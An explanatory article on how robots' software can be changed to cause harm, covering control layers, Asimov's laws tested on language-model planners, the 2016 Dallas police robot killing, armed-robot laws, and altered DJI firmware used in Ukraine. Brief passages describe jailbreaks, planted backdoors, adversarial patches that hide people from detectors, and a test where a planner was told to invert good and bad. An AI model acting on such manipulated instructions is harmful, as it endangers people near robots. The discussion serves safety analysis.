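# Can robots be reprogrammed to harm people, and why are large robot fleets hard to control?

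## How a robot's behaviour is set, and how it can be changed

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a computer. Robots include welding arms in car factories, vacuum cleaners, camera drones, driverless taxis and humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape). In all of them, software determines when the motors turn and how hard, and people can change that software.

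Industrial robots are reprogrammable by definition. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, ISO (2021), defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The industry association IFR, in its notes on the standard's 2012 edition, explains that "reprogrammable" means someone can change the programmed motions "without physical alteration". IEEE's *Industrial robots* classes a machine that can only move one part between two presses as fixed automation, not a robot.

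People can reprogram a robot to do harm. The practical questions are who can change which part, and what still limits the robot's motion afterwards. The owner, the maker, a maintenance technician, the supplier of an AI model and an intruder can each change different parts of the robot, and software cannot change some parts at all.

### From a request to a motor

Suppose that someone asks a household humanoid, "bring me the cup". The request passes through about six layers before anything moves. Each layer mixes code that engineers wrote by hand, settings (numbers that an engineer or user enters, also called parameters) and models that a computer learned from data. The mix differs from product to product, but a typical new robot looks something like this:

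| Layer | Written by hand | Settings | Learned from data | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Accounts, permissions, update server | Which robots get which software version | Speech recognition, large AI models | Maker, cloud provider |
| Planner | List of commands the planner may use, instructions in plain English | Distance at which to halt for a person | Language model | Maker, model supplier, outside developers |
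| Perception | Camera and sensor drivers | Calibration, confidence thresholds | Recognition of objects and people | Maker |
| Motion controller | In older robots, the equations for balance and paths | Speed, force and reach limits | In newer robots, most of the movement itself | Maker, sometimes the installer |
| Firmware | Nearly everything | Current limits, joint limits | Rarely anything | Maker, parts supplier, technician |
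| Motors and brakes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone with tools |

The cloud service is a set of distant computers that the robot reaches through a network. For example, developers send requests over the internet to Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planning model of July 2026, and declare which low-level controls it may use, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The cloud is too slow to keep a robot upright, because the control loops on board have deadlines of 1 to 10 milliseconds, according to *SoK*, a review of 89 studies of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025). In the review's model, the cloud handles slower work such as learning, collecting measurements from robots, and software updates.

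The planner breaks the request into steps: walk to the table, find the cup, grasp it, walk back, hand it over. In many new robots, the planner is a large language model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that passes each step to a second model and tracks progress until the task is complete. The second model takes in camera images and words and outputs robot actions as numbers. Engineers steer a language model partly with written instructions, so altering a few sentences can change what the robot does.

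*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes perception as the layer that turns vision, laser ranging, sound and the robot's sense of its own joints into a representation that the planner can use. A model learns what a cup or a person looks like from a great many pictures, not from rules that someone wrote. The layers that depend on perception have no information about anything it misses.

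The motion controller receives a target, such as a position for the hand or a speed for the body, and uses sensor readings to correct the movement continuously. If the hand keeps missing the target, the planner may have to choose another. *Physical AI* (2026) also describes mixed designs, in which a learned controller runs on top of conventional software that estimates the robot's position and drives the joints.

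*Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement from the American humanoid maker Figure, gives the clearest example of how far learning has moved into the lower layers of robot control. The system's slowest layer interprets scenes and language, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the fastest layer, a neural network with 10 million learned numbers, on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and in over 200,000 parallel simulations. Figure says this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can't search the network for a line that caps the speed of a step, as they could with the old code. To change its behaviour, someone must retrain it, replace its file or add a limit outside it, then test whether the change worked.

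In some robots, a safety filter between the controller and the motors corrects commands that would cause a collision. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the filter's guarantee holds only with the right settings.

Firmware is the low-level software stored in a robot's devices, for example in the small computer beside each motor that turns a joint target into electric current. It sits beneath all the other software, so conventional security checks often miss tampering there, as Surve and colleagues note. People replaced the firmware in consumer drones for the war in Ukraine. The hardware still limits what a reprogrammed robot can do. Each motor has a maximum torque that no software can raise, so a robot vacuum cleaner can't exert more force than its motors allow, whatever program it runs.

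The effect of a change depends on where it is made. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which describes a model that runs on the robot itself, recommends that builders not rely on the model for safety but add separate low-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, as well as safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Someone who rewrites the planner's instructions still has to get past these safeguards, while someone who can rewrite the controllers and firmware may be limited only by the hardware.

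### Five routes to harm

Reprogramming a robot is one way to make it hurt people, but sometimes there are easier ways. A warehouse robot, for example, may carry shelves among human workers.

- Intended behaviour that proves dangerous: the robot takes a blind corner at the speed its maker approved and hits a worker.
- Repurposing: someone puts a bomb on the robot and sends it out on an ordinary delivery.
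- Reprogramming: someone shortens the distance at which the robot brakes for people.
- Misleading inputs: a printed pattern on a jacket keeps the camera software from recognising the wearer as a person.
- Malfunction: a worn brake lets the robot roll down a ramp.

Repurposing means using a robot for an end its maker did not intend, without changing its software. Reprogramming means changing the software, the settings or the trained model. Giving a warehouse robot a new address is neither, because that is part of its job. Repurposing and reprogramming call for different defences. Locks on the software are useless against repurposing, because a repurposed robot runs exactly what its maker installed. Better rules may not help either. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, discuss a robot ordered to deliver a cake that is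 really a bomb. If the robot has only the wording of the order to go on, no written rule can catch the deception.

A misleading input differs from reprogramming because it leaves the robot's software and model unchanged, although an attacker can use either to make the robot do the wrong thing. Once the jacket is gone, the warehouse robot works as before. Surve and colleagues report an experiment in which printed patches let 61 to 74% of people escape detection by an unaltered image-recognition program. A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, is also a misleading input. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody planted in the software or the model, so it counts as reprogramming even if it stays dormant for years.

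Different causes of a change in a robot's behaviour can look alike from the outside. A robot that fails to brake may have a worn part or an altered setting, and investigators need a record of software changes to tell which.

It is hard to say how often attackers use any of these routes. In a 2025 review, Surve and colleagues list 39 types of attack relevant to humanoids, but researchers demonstrated many of them in laboratories or on other machines, and the review found no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. The list is good evidence that these attacks are possible, but not of how common they are. Robots can also harm people without an attacker, through their intended behaviour or a malfunction.

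### Why "never harm a human" is not a rule that anyone can enter

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, are a familiar attempt to prevent harm by ranking a ban on it above a robot's other rules. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The laws go wrong even in that story, when a robot on Mercury runs in circles because obeying an order would put it in danger.

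For decades engineers could not try out Asimov's Three Laws because, as roboticists explained in 2009, the laws "are in English" and there was no way to program them. Now anyone can paste them into the instructions of a language model that plans a robot's actions. Sermanet and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and compared its verdicts on proposed actions with those of human raters. The model agreed with people 85.1% of the time with the Three Laws and 83.6% of the time with no rules, on a slightly different question. The laws helped more when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. Agreement was then 65.1% with the laws and 33.6% without, though the researchers point out that the question used without rules was easier to corrupt.

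These are old models, and newer ones are better at reading text. But reading the First Law isn't enough to obey it, because no motor takes "harm" as an input. The robot also has to recognise that a person is there, predict that a particular movement will injure that person, and have some other course of action that injures nobody.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well the leading models of September 2025 recognise and respond to physical danger, using scenarios based on American hospital injury records. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best scores were lower for predicting how an action would change the risk (74%) and how severe the resulting injury would be (66%). All the model families did worse on video than on text,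 which matters because a robot's input is much closer to video. When asked to identify the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about a metre.

Google has since released better models. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the company's safest so far on tests of human proximity and can stop a robot when somebody comes too close. This is the developer's own assessment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the equivalent feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

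Even a robot that recognised and predicted harm perfectly would still have to compare its alternatives. A surgical robot that took the First Law literally could refuse a life-saving operation, because surgery begins with a cut. Sermanet and colleagues use this example, and they had a language model amend the law until it required the robot to minimise harm instead. This allows the operation, but the robot must now weigh one injury against another, which is much harder than obeying a prohibition. Doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot holding one end of a wardrobe on a staircase will hurt someone if it lets go. In Sermanet and colleagues' normal and hostile tests combined, the rule set that agreed best with people was almost 300,000 characters long and reached 84.3% agreement.

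To prevent injuries, engineers set limits on quantities a robot can measure, such as its top speed, its maximum force, and its minimum distance from anything that might be a person. A part of the robot that exists only to prevent injury in this way is called a safety function. Safety functions are narrow, and a force limit will not stop a robot from handing someone the wrong pills. But engineers can test them, and they work even though the robot doesn't understand what harm is.

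### Safety and security

A safety function protects against accidents, but it may not protect against people who intend harm. Protection against such adversaries is called security. Safety engineers estimate how often a part will fail by chance, whereas an adversary can choose the worst moment to attack.

A safety function that software can alter is only as good as the security of that software. Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner and brakes when anything comes within two metres. Both the scanner and the brakes are reliable, and the maker has tested them thousands of times. If the two-metre distance is stored in a file that anyone on the warehouse network can edit, those tests show that the robot is safe only as long as nobody changes the file. An intruder could set the distance to zero, and the robot would run into people even though its scanner and brakes still worked.

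The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) includes "protection against corruption" of software and data among its health and safety requirements for machinery. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan (2026), who works for a maker of software-testing tools, notes in the trade press. According to *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, makers must protect safety-relevant software and data against accidental and deliberate tampering, and the machine must be able to record every intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A technical standard, EN 50742, sets out a way to comply. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes the standard's aim as keeping outside interference from compromising a machine's safety functions, rather than IT security in general.

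The strongest protection is to build the limit into hardware that can't be changed over a network, using a separate circuit or a motor too weak to exceed the limit. But this makes mistakes harder to fix. If a two-metre limit turns out to be too short, the maker can correct it in a software file in an afternoon, whereas changing a hardware limit requires a visit to every robot.

### Stops, updates and fleets

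When prevention fails, an emergency stop lets a person halt a robot's dangerous motion at once. The European regulation lists it separately from the normal stop, which ends a job, and the operational stop, which pauses work and may leave the motors powered. A red button that cuts power to the motors works whatever the software is doing, while a stop button in a phone app works only if the app, the network and the robot's own software are all working.

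Often no one is close enough to press a stop button, so the robot has to put itself into a safe state. This is the condition its designers expected to do the least harm when something fails. For the warehouse robot, that means motors off and brakes on. Because the designers choose the safe state in advance, it can be wrong in a situation they didn't think of, such as when the robot has stopped on someone's foot and the brakes hold it there.

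Makers correct such mistakes and add features with over-the-air updates, which send new software through a network to devices already sold or in use. This lets a maker change every robot it has sold without physical access to any of them, and anyone who takes over the maker's update server can do the same. Surve and colleagues list malicious updates as a threat to humanoids, based on warnings from the American road-safety regulator that such an attack on cars could spread before anyone detected it.

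A fleet is a group of robots that run the same software under one maker or operator. A single update can fix or introduce a flaw in ten thousand of them overnight. A robot's safe state may also be less safe when many robots enter it at once. One warehouse robot that stops with its brakes on blocks an aisle until somebody pushes it aside, but two hundred that stop in the same minute may also block the fire exits.

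## The Dallas police robot, used to kill without being reprogrammed

On the evening of 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas, Texas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians before police cornered him in a nearby college. Early the next morning they killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot, the first time an American police force had killed anyone with a robot.

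### What the officers and the robot did

Johnson had taken cover behind a corner, and a hallway about nine metres long separated him from the officers. His bullets went through the thin interior walls, so the officers had no safe cover, and they feared for any students still in the building. Negotiators talked with him for several hours. He taunted them, claimed to have planted bombs around the city (searches later found none) and refused to surrender.

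The officers considered a heavy rifle, but its bullets could have passed through the walls of an occupied building. They also considered roping down the outside or breaking in through the ceiling, but decided that both were too dangerous for the people who would have to do it, which left the robot. David Brown, then the police chief, said soon afterwards that he had decided to use it because negotiations had failed, according to KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting*.

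The machine was a Remotec ANDROS, a remotely driven vehicle with a mechanical arm. A subsidiary of the defence company Northrop Grumman builds it for bomb squads, soldiers and police. Officers chose the target, drove the robot to a wall near Johnson and detonated the charge at about 2:30 a.m. The blast damaged the arm, but the robot still worked.

Software locks were no help here because authorised users repurposed the robot through its ordinary controls. The maker could hardly have blocked explosive charges either, since bomb squads use robots to place small charges that break open or disable suspicious objects. Dallas police had used robots in a similar way in June 2015, when they fired water charges to breach the windshield of a gunman's van and disable the pipe bombs inside. That gunman was already dead, but in 2016 the operators knew that the man near the charge was alive.

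Only a person or a rule could have stopped the robot. Brown could have refused, or a law or department policy could have forbidden him to agree.

Every police shooting in Dallas has to go before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Prosecutors presented this case to one, and on 31 January 2018 it declined to charge any officer. The decision closed the case without settling whether police should use robots this way, because a grand jury's refusal to charge doesn't set a precedent. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the official account at the time. KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges* reports that the authorities had withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. Body-camera video of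 the negotiations came out only in July 2021, after a public-records request.

### The dispute over killing at a distance

Defenders of the police say the robot went where an officer would otherwise have had to go. Johnson had already shot fourteen officers and might have shot anyone who walked down that hallway. Defenders add that the ordinary law on lethal force already covers such a killing, because it depends on whether the person posed a grave enough threat, and using a robot doesn't change that. Police snipers also kill from a distance, as one did in the 2015 van attack.

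Critics reply that distance makes killing easier, because a robot removes the danger to officers, which is one reason police hesitate before an assault. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a ban on armed robots in 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that the veto would enable police to "kill more often", according to Davis Vanguard's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AB 2681, Supports Implementation of the RoboCop*. Newsom argued in the Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that robots protect officers from armed suspects behind barricades. But his example was robots that use less-lethal force to drive suspects into the open, so his argument is a good reason to let police put some devices on robots but a weaker reason to let them kill with robots.

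The two sides disagree most about whether police can wait. If officers can stay out of range and send a machine forward, they may also have time to wait, which makes the threat that justifies killing less immediate. The Dallas officers said they couldn't wait because Johnson might come round the corner shooting at any moment. That is plausible given the thin walls, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a suspect who is alone in a house with police well back from it. One killing isn't enough to show whether robots make police kill more often.

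Critics also complained that no policy covered the act. Texas law did not require police to have a policy on force by robot until 2021. That year the Texas Legislature passed *H.B. No. 1758*, which regulates force by "drone" and defines the word to include ground vehicles and robotic devices, whether a person or software drives them. Under the law, as set out in FindLaw's *Limitation on Use of Force by Drone*, police may use force through such a machine only if the force is lawful on other grounds, no autonomous machine delivers deadly force, and the department has already filed a written policy with the state and follows it. Because officers drove the Dallas robot themselves, a Texas department could lawfully do the same now if the threat justified it and the department met the policy requirement.

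### San Francisco grants the power and takes it back

San Francisco debated the same power in advance. California requires police departments to get their local governing body's approval for policies on certain equipment. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy that allowed robots to deliver explosive charges in extreme circumstances, either to breach a building that held a violent or armed person or to incapacitate that person. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022) called this a last resort and acknowledged that the charges could kill. The department had acquired its robots between 2010 and 2017, but this was its first policy to address using them for force.

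The policy had two main safeguards. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise a potentially deadly use of a robot, and the department said it had no plans to put firearms on its robots. Neither safeguard would have prevented the killing in Dallas, where the chief made the decision himself and the robot carried no gun.

A week after the approval, following protests outside City Hall and widespread criticism, the supervisors voted on 6 December to ban deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to committee. One of them, Gordon Mar, said he had become uneasy about the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The Associated Press report in OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) calls the second vote unanimous,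 but Matt Guariglia, a critic of the policy, gives the count as 8 to 3 in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now*. Guariglia expected the reversal to matter in later negotiations because the police would now have to argue for lifting a ban.

The two votes left the robots unchanged but determined whether an officer who used one to kill would be breaking the rules. Although such a rule depends on people obeying it, unlike a software lock, it applies to the chief's decision in Dallas to use a robot to kill.

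### What the robot makers promised

On 6 October 2022, two months before the San Francisco votes, six robotics organisations published an open letter against arming their products. The six were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They were responding to popular videos in which people had strapped guns to legged robots. Crowe (2022) reprints the letter in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* and notes that some of the robots in the videos came from companies that signed it.

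The signatories promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review, "when possible", how customers planned to use the robots, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The letter exempts existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. It would not have applied to Dallas even if it had existed in 2016, because the police were enforcing the law and their bomb-disposal robot came from a company that had not signed.

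A maker has the most influence before it sells a robot, when it can turn away a suspicious buyer. It has much less afterwards, though it can refuse repairs, spare parts and further sales, and can close the owner's account if the robot depends on its cloud service. But it first has to find out what the owner has done, and by then the robot may have a new owner. Open Robotics publishes open-source software that anyone can download, so it often has no customer to review. Contreras (2022) reported in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* that Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, appeared in the videos with modifications the company had not authorised.

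The technical features may also miss a weapon mounted on a robot's back, because the weapon need not connect to the robot's software. A legged robot might register the extra load on its motors, but a rifle can weigh about the same as the cameras and sensors that owners are supposed to mount there.

Armed legged robots kept appearing after the pledge. A December 2022 note in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) describes a video from a Chinese company in which a drone sets down a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. In July 2026 the law firm Mintz mentioned American sellers of robots with flamethrowers, and people who mount machine guns on robot dogs, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). These reports describe products and demonstrations, not attacks on people. Neither names the robots'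 makers, so they don't show whether any signatory broke the pledge. They do show that the pledge has not stopped people from building such machines. The signatories expected roughly this, since they conceded in their letter that the commitment alone was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

### Laws on armed robots in 2025 and 2026

Boston Dynamics kept pressing for a law, and in July 2025 one of its lawyers testified alongside two industry bodies for a Massachusetts ban on weaponized robots (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). The state's House passed a version of the ban by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The bill then went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after the formal session was scheduled to end. Mintz had described the bill as the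 most advanced of its kind in the country.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly build, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody and up to five years in prison. The ban would cover remotely driven robots as well as autonomous ones, and explosives as well as guns. It would exempt the Department of Defense, the state's National Guard, and defence companies when they are working under contract. The attorney general could also grant waivers, including for work on technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots.

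The bill's exemption for police is narrower than summaries suggest. Mintz describes it as covering bomb disposal and emergencies that involve imminent threats. But the bill's emergency clause permits only "the destruction of property" when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, not killing a suspect. A department might still argue that it had sent an explosive charge to breach a building, a use mentioned in San Francisco's policy, and a court would then have to decide what the charge was for. Police would also have to report each use of an armed robot, including its target and purpose, so outsiders would at least learn that it had happened.

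A ban like this would probably deter open sellers most, since a company can't easily advertise a flamethrower robot if each sale risks a prison term. It would be less of a deterrent to someone who already intends murder, which carries a far longer sentence.

California's bill was much milder, with fines of $100 to $2,000 (CalMatters, *AB 2681*, 2024). It passed both chambers without a vote against (ACLU California Action, 2024), but Newsom vetoed it because he wanted to preserve police uses.

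New York State has separate bills for the public and the police. One, described in BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025), would prohibit anyone from making, selling or using armed robots and drones in the state. The other would stop police from using armed robots, as well as unarmed robots that might injure someone or that carry out surveillance, according to the New York State Senate's *2025-A7180* (2025). The Senate versions of both bills went to committee in January 2026.

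The New York City police department's ban on armed robots is only an internal policy, Hoodline (2026) reports, so the department could drop it. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill on 30 April 2026 to put a ban into city law, and it was in committee in May. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), the bill would forbid police to use or threaten to use an armed robot, or to use any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause physical injury". The second part would apply even to an unarmed robot, such as one that officers drove into a person. The bill does not cover drones.

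## Consumer drones with replaced firmware in the war in Ukraine

The Dallas police did not change their robot's software, but in the war in Ukraine, Russian volunteers have replaced the firmware in consumer drones from the Chinese maker DJI. They claim to have modified 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, though nobody has verified that number. Even if the real number is far lower, this is the clearest case so far of people reprogramming civilian robots in large numbers for use against other people.

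Both armies use consumer quadcopters, small four-rotor aircraft that hobbyists, film crews and rescue teams fly to take pictures. They can hover, follow a moving car and send live video to a pilot several kilometres away. DJI publicly opposes military use and has halted sales to Russia and Ukraine, but both sides typically get the drones through third parties, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

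### What DJI's software limited and what it broadcast

*Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, a security study from early 2023 by Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, put DJI's share of the consumer drone market at 94%. The company's software therefore set the limits for nearly all hobby pilots. It capped a drone's height, speed and distance, and the flight controller checked a stored list of no-fly zones, which covered sites such as airports, prisons and military bases.

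Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes how the strictest zones worked. A drone inside one could not take off. A drone that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. If it got in anyway, it landed by itself, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not control its height. Some users could apply to DJI for permission to fly in a zone.

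These limits governed where and how a drone flew, not what it carried or who was underneath, so they were little defence against repurposing.

DJI's drones also broadcast a signal called DroneID, which gives the positions of the drone, its take-off point and its pilot. DJI meant it for the police and for operators of sites such as airports. Many people believed that only these users could read it, partly because of statements that DJI later withdrew. Schiller and colleagues built a receiver from cheap standard parts and found that the signal wasn't encrypted, so anyone nearby with similar equipment, including enemy soldiers, could use it to find the pilot.

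DJI encrypted and signed its firmware to keep users from replacing it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a device can use it to check that new software comes from the maker. This protection is hard to maintain on a product that anyone can buy and study for months. Schiller and colleagues found 16 security flaws across four of the five DJI devices they tested, and some of the flaws gave them enough control to potentially disable the limits. DJI fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

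### What the "1001" firmware removed

In July 2023 a group of Russian volunteers began offering software tools for use at the front. Within weeks the group presented "1001", an altered version of DJI's firmware for the Mavic 3, a quadcopter that both armies fly. It later adapted 1001 to other models.

The 1001 firmware mostly removes features and limits, as Shakirov describes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. A drone with 1001 no longer broadcasts DroneID, so receivers that rely on that signal cannot detect it. It ignores no-fly zones and DJI's limits on height and distance. It can also fly without satellite navigation, which makes it harder to mislead with false GPS signals. The Record also reports that the firmware allows larger batteries. Users cannot restore DJI's software after installing 1001.

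The pilot still chooses the target when a drone runs 1001, and soldiers were using consumer drones for war before that firmware existed. Schiller and colleagues wrote in early 2023 that armed forces and civilians used them to track enemy troops and guide artillery fire. That was repurposing, as in Dallas, and so is fixing a weapon to a drone. The new firmware protected pilots and made the drones harder to detect and jam, so an army could get more use out of each drone.

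The group distributed 1001 through service centres rather than as a public download. Owners had to bring in their drones, and staff installed the firmware from a laptop that the group had supplied. Shakirov thinks the developers wanted to keep the firmware from civilians and from the Ukrainians, though there are occasional reports of leaked copies.

### How many drones?

By August 2024 the group claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones at over 400 service centres, most of them in the war zone. It claimed 100,000 on 16 August and 200,000 on 2 March 2025. The service centres reported the figure of 250,000 at the end of May.

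Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, doubted the 2024 figure, and DroneXL notes that nobody can check it independently. Shakirov finds the numbers more plausible. An increase from 100,000 to 200,000 between August and March would mean roughly 500 drones a day, or one or two per centre, but this shows only that the centres could have done the work. The developers have an interest in looking important to the war effort, and no outsider has published a count.

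Even with an accurate total, it would be hard to estimate how much harm the drones have done, because the total would include drones that have since crashed or been shot down and many that only ever carried a camera.

### The attacks on the firmware's own servers

In mid-2025 intruders broke into the servers that supplied the 1001 firmware to service centres. They displayed a false message on the installation laptops and then switched the servers off. The group behind 1001 told hundreds of centres to stop using the laptops until further notice, which halted installations.

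The worst outcome would have been a backdoor in the firmware, which the centres would then have installed in every drone they modified. The developers at first called this risk "extremely low", and later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. The evidence for this comes mainly from the developers, who had good reason to reassure their users.

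The attack's effect is unclear. Shakirov estimates that a pause could have deprived Russia of 500 to 560 modified drones a day, but 1001 was not the only way to modify a drone, and he doesn't know how long the pause lasted. There is no sign that drones already running the firmware stopped working. Nobody had claimed responsibility when he wrote, though he considers Ukrainian intelligence a reasonable guess.

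Ukraine did claim an earlier attack, in February 2024, on a different volunteer project that made software for drone controllers and monitors. According to Kyiv Post, Ukrainian military intelligence said that the attack had cut Russian forces off from their drones. Shakirov describes a smaller effect, saying that users could not update their controllers through the project's servers while the attack lasted. This account is probably safer to rely on, since the agency had an interest in reporting a success.

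Like DJI's customers, both projects depended on a central service. Volunteers had freed the drones from DJI's control, but they needed a service of their own to supply hundreds of centres with regular updates, and anyone who got into it could disrupt all the centres at once. Restricting the firmware to approved laptops made this worse, because a file that anyone could copy would have been much harder to cut off, though the Ukrainians could also have copied it.

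### Drone attacks on civilians

On 28 September 2024, Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling in Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine close to the front line. A drone took off from a roof, followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped an explosive beside her, wounding her in the neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) matched her account to two videos that channels linked to the Russian military had posted online.

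Human Rights Watch counted her case among at least 45 Russian drone strikes in two parts of the Kherson area that appeared to be deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian property. Its researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses, and analysed 83 videos from the military-linked channels. They compared landmarks in the footage with satellite images and street photographs to locate the attacks. In eight of the 45 cases, they could check witness accounts against a video of the attack. The city council reported that drones killed at least 30 civilians in Kherson and injured 483 between May and mid-December 2024. Over the same months, the population of Antonivka, a suburb on the river that separates the two armies, fell by about half.

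Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). About 89% of these casualties were in Ukrainian-controlled territory. Kherson region accounted for 62% of those, with 179 people killed and 1,481 injured, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*.

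The attacks have continued. In August 2025, short-range drones killed 58 civilians and injured 272, more casualties than any other weapon caused that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Short and Long-Range Weapons Devastate Lives* (2025). The mission's latest monthly count, in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), is for October 2026, when short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380. They caused 19% of all civilian casualties that month, while long-range missiles and drones caused more than half.

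In Kherson region, all weapons together killed 6 civilians and injured 105 that October, fewer than in previous months. The mission suggests that a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain the decrease. During the ceasefire, mines still caused civilian casualties in the region, but the mission documented none from attacks.

The UN totals are minimums, because the mission counts only casualties it has verified. They are less complete for Russian-occupied territory and Russia, where the mission lacks access and could not verify most of the casualties that Russian authorities reported. Those authorities said attacks in October killed at least 90 people in occupied territory, while the mission's verified count includes 12.

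These figures do not show how many of the drones ran altered firmware, so it would be wrong to attribute all the casualties the UN counted to 1001. "Short-range drones" is a broad category that includes first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies as if from a cockpit and which may not be made by DJI. Human Rights Watch identified drones from two Chinese companies, DJI and Autel, and from a Russian organisation called Sudoplatov. It did so partly by comparing the display in the videos with known examples, which can identify a model but not whether its firmware is original.

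The replaced firmware may have made some attacks easier, but human pilots chose most of the targets, including a woman on a bicycle. The pilots watched live video as they flew, and Human Rights Watch concluded from the footage that they knew what they were attacking. The military-linked channels published maps of "red zones" and announced that Russian forces would strike any moving vehicle there. Human Rights Watch describes the attacks as apparent war crimes and crimes against humanity, and says that the Russian government did not answer its letter.

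### DJI's limits as a safeguard

DJI's limits probably prevented a good deal of careless flying, since a drone wouldn't take off near an airport even if its owner didn't know the airport was there. But some owners were already modifying their drones to remove the limits in 2017, and DJI changed its software to stop this, according to SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). The company also warned that a modified drone could fly unstably. Six years later, motivated by the war, the developers of 1001 removed the limits anyway.

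DJI then ended mandatory blocking in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its apps there would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who approaches one gets an alert but can fly on. DJI had begun making the same change in ten European countries a year earlier (DJI, 2024).

DJI argued that it had introduced the blocks voluntarily in 2013, when consumer drones were new and had few rules. Since then the American aviation regulator, the FAA, has mapped restricted airspace and required most drones to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic licence plate. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, compared drones with light aircraft, saying that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere, so the pilot is responsible. DJI also said the change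 would help emergency services, which sometimes need to fly where the software used to stop them. The FAA told Hunterbrook that it doesn't require manufacturers to block flights.

Critics replied that DJI had removed a working protection and left airports, prisons and military bases to defend themselves. They also objected that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones lighter than 250 grams, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes. These drones lost the blocks too. On 9 January 2025, a drone in this weight class had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. It may not have been transmitting Remote ID, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by other means. DJI said it had planned the change months before the collision, DroneXL (2025) reports.

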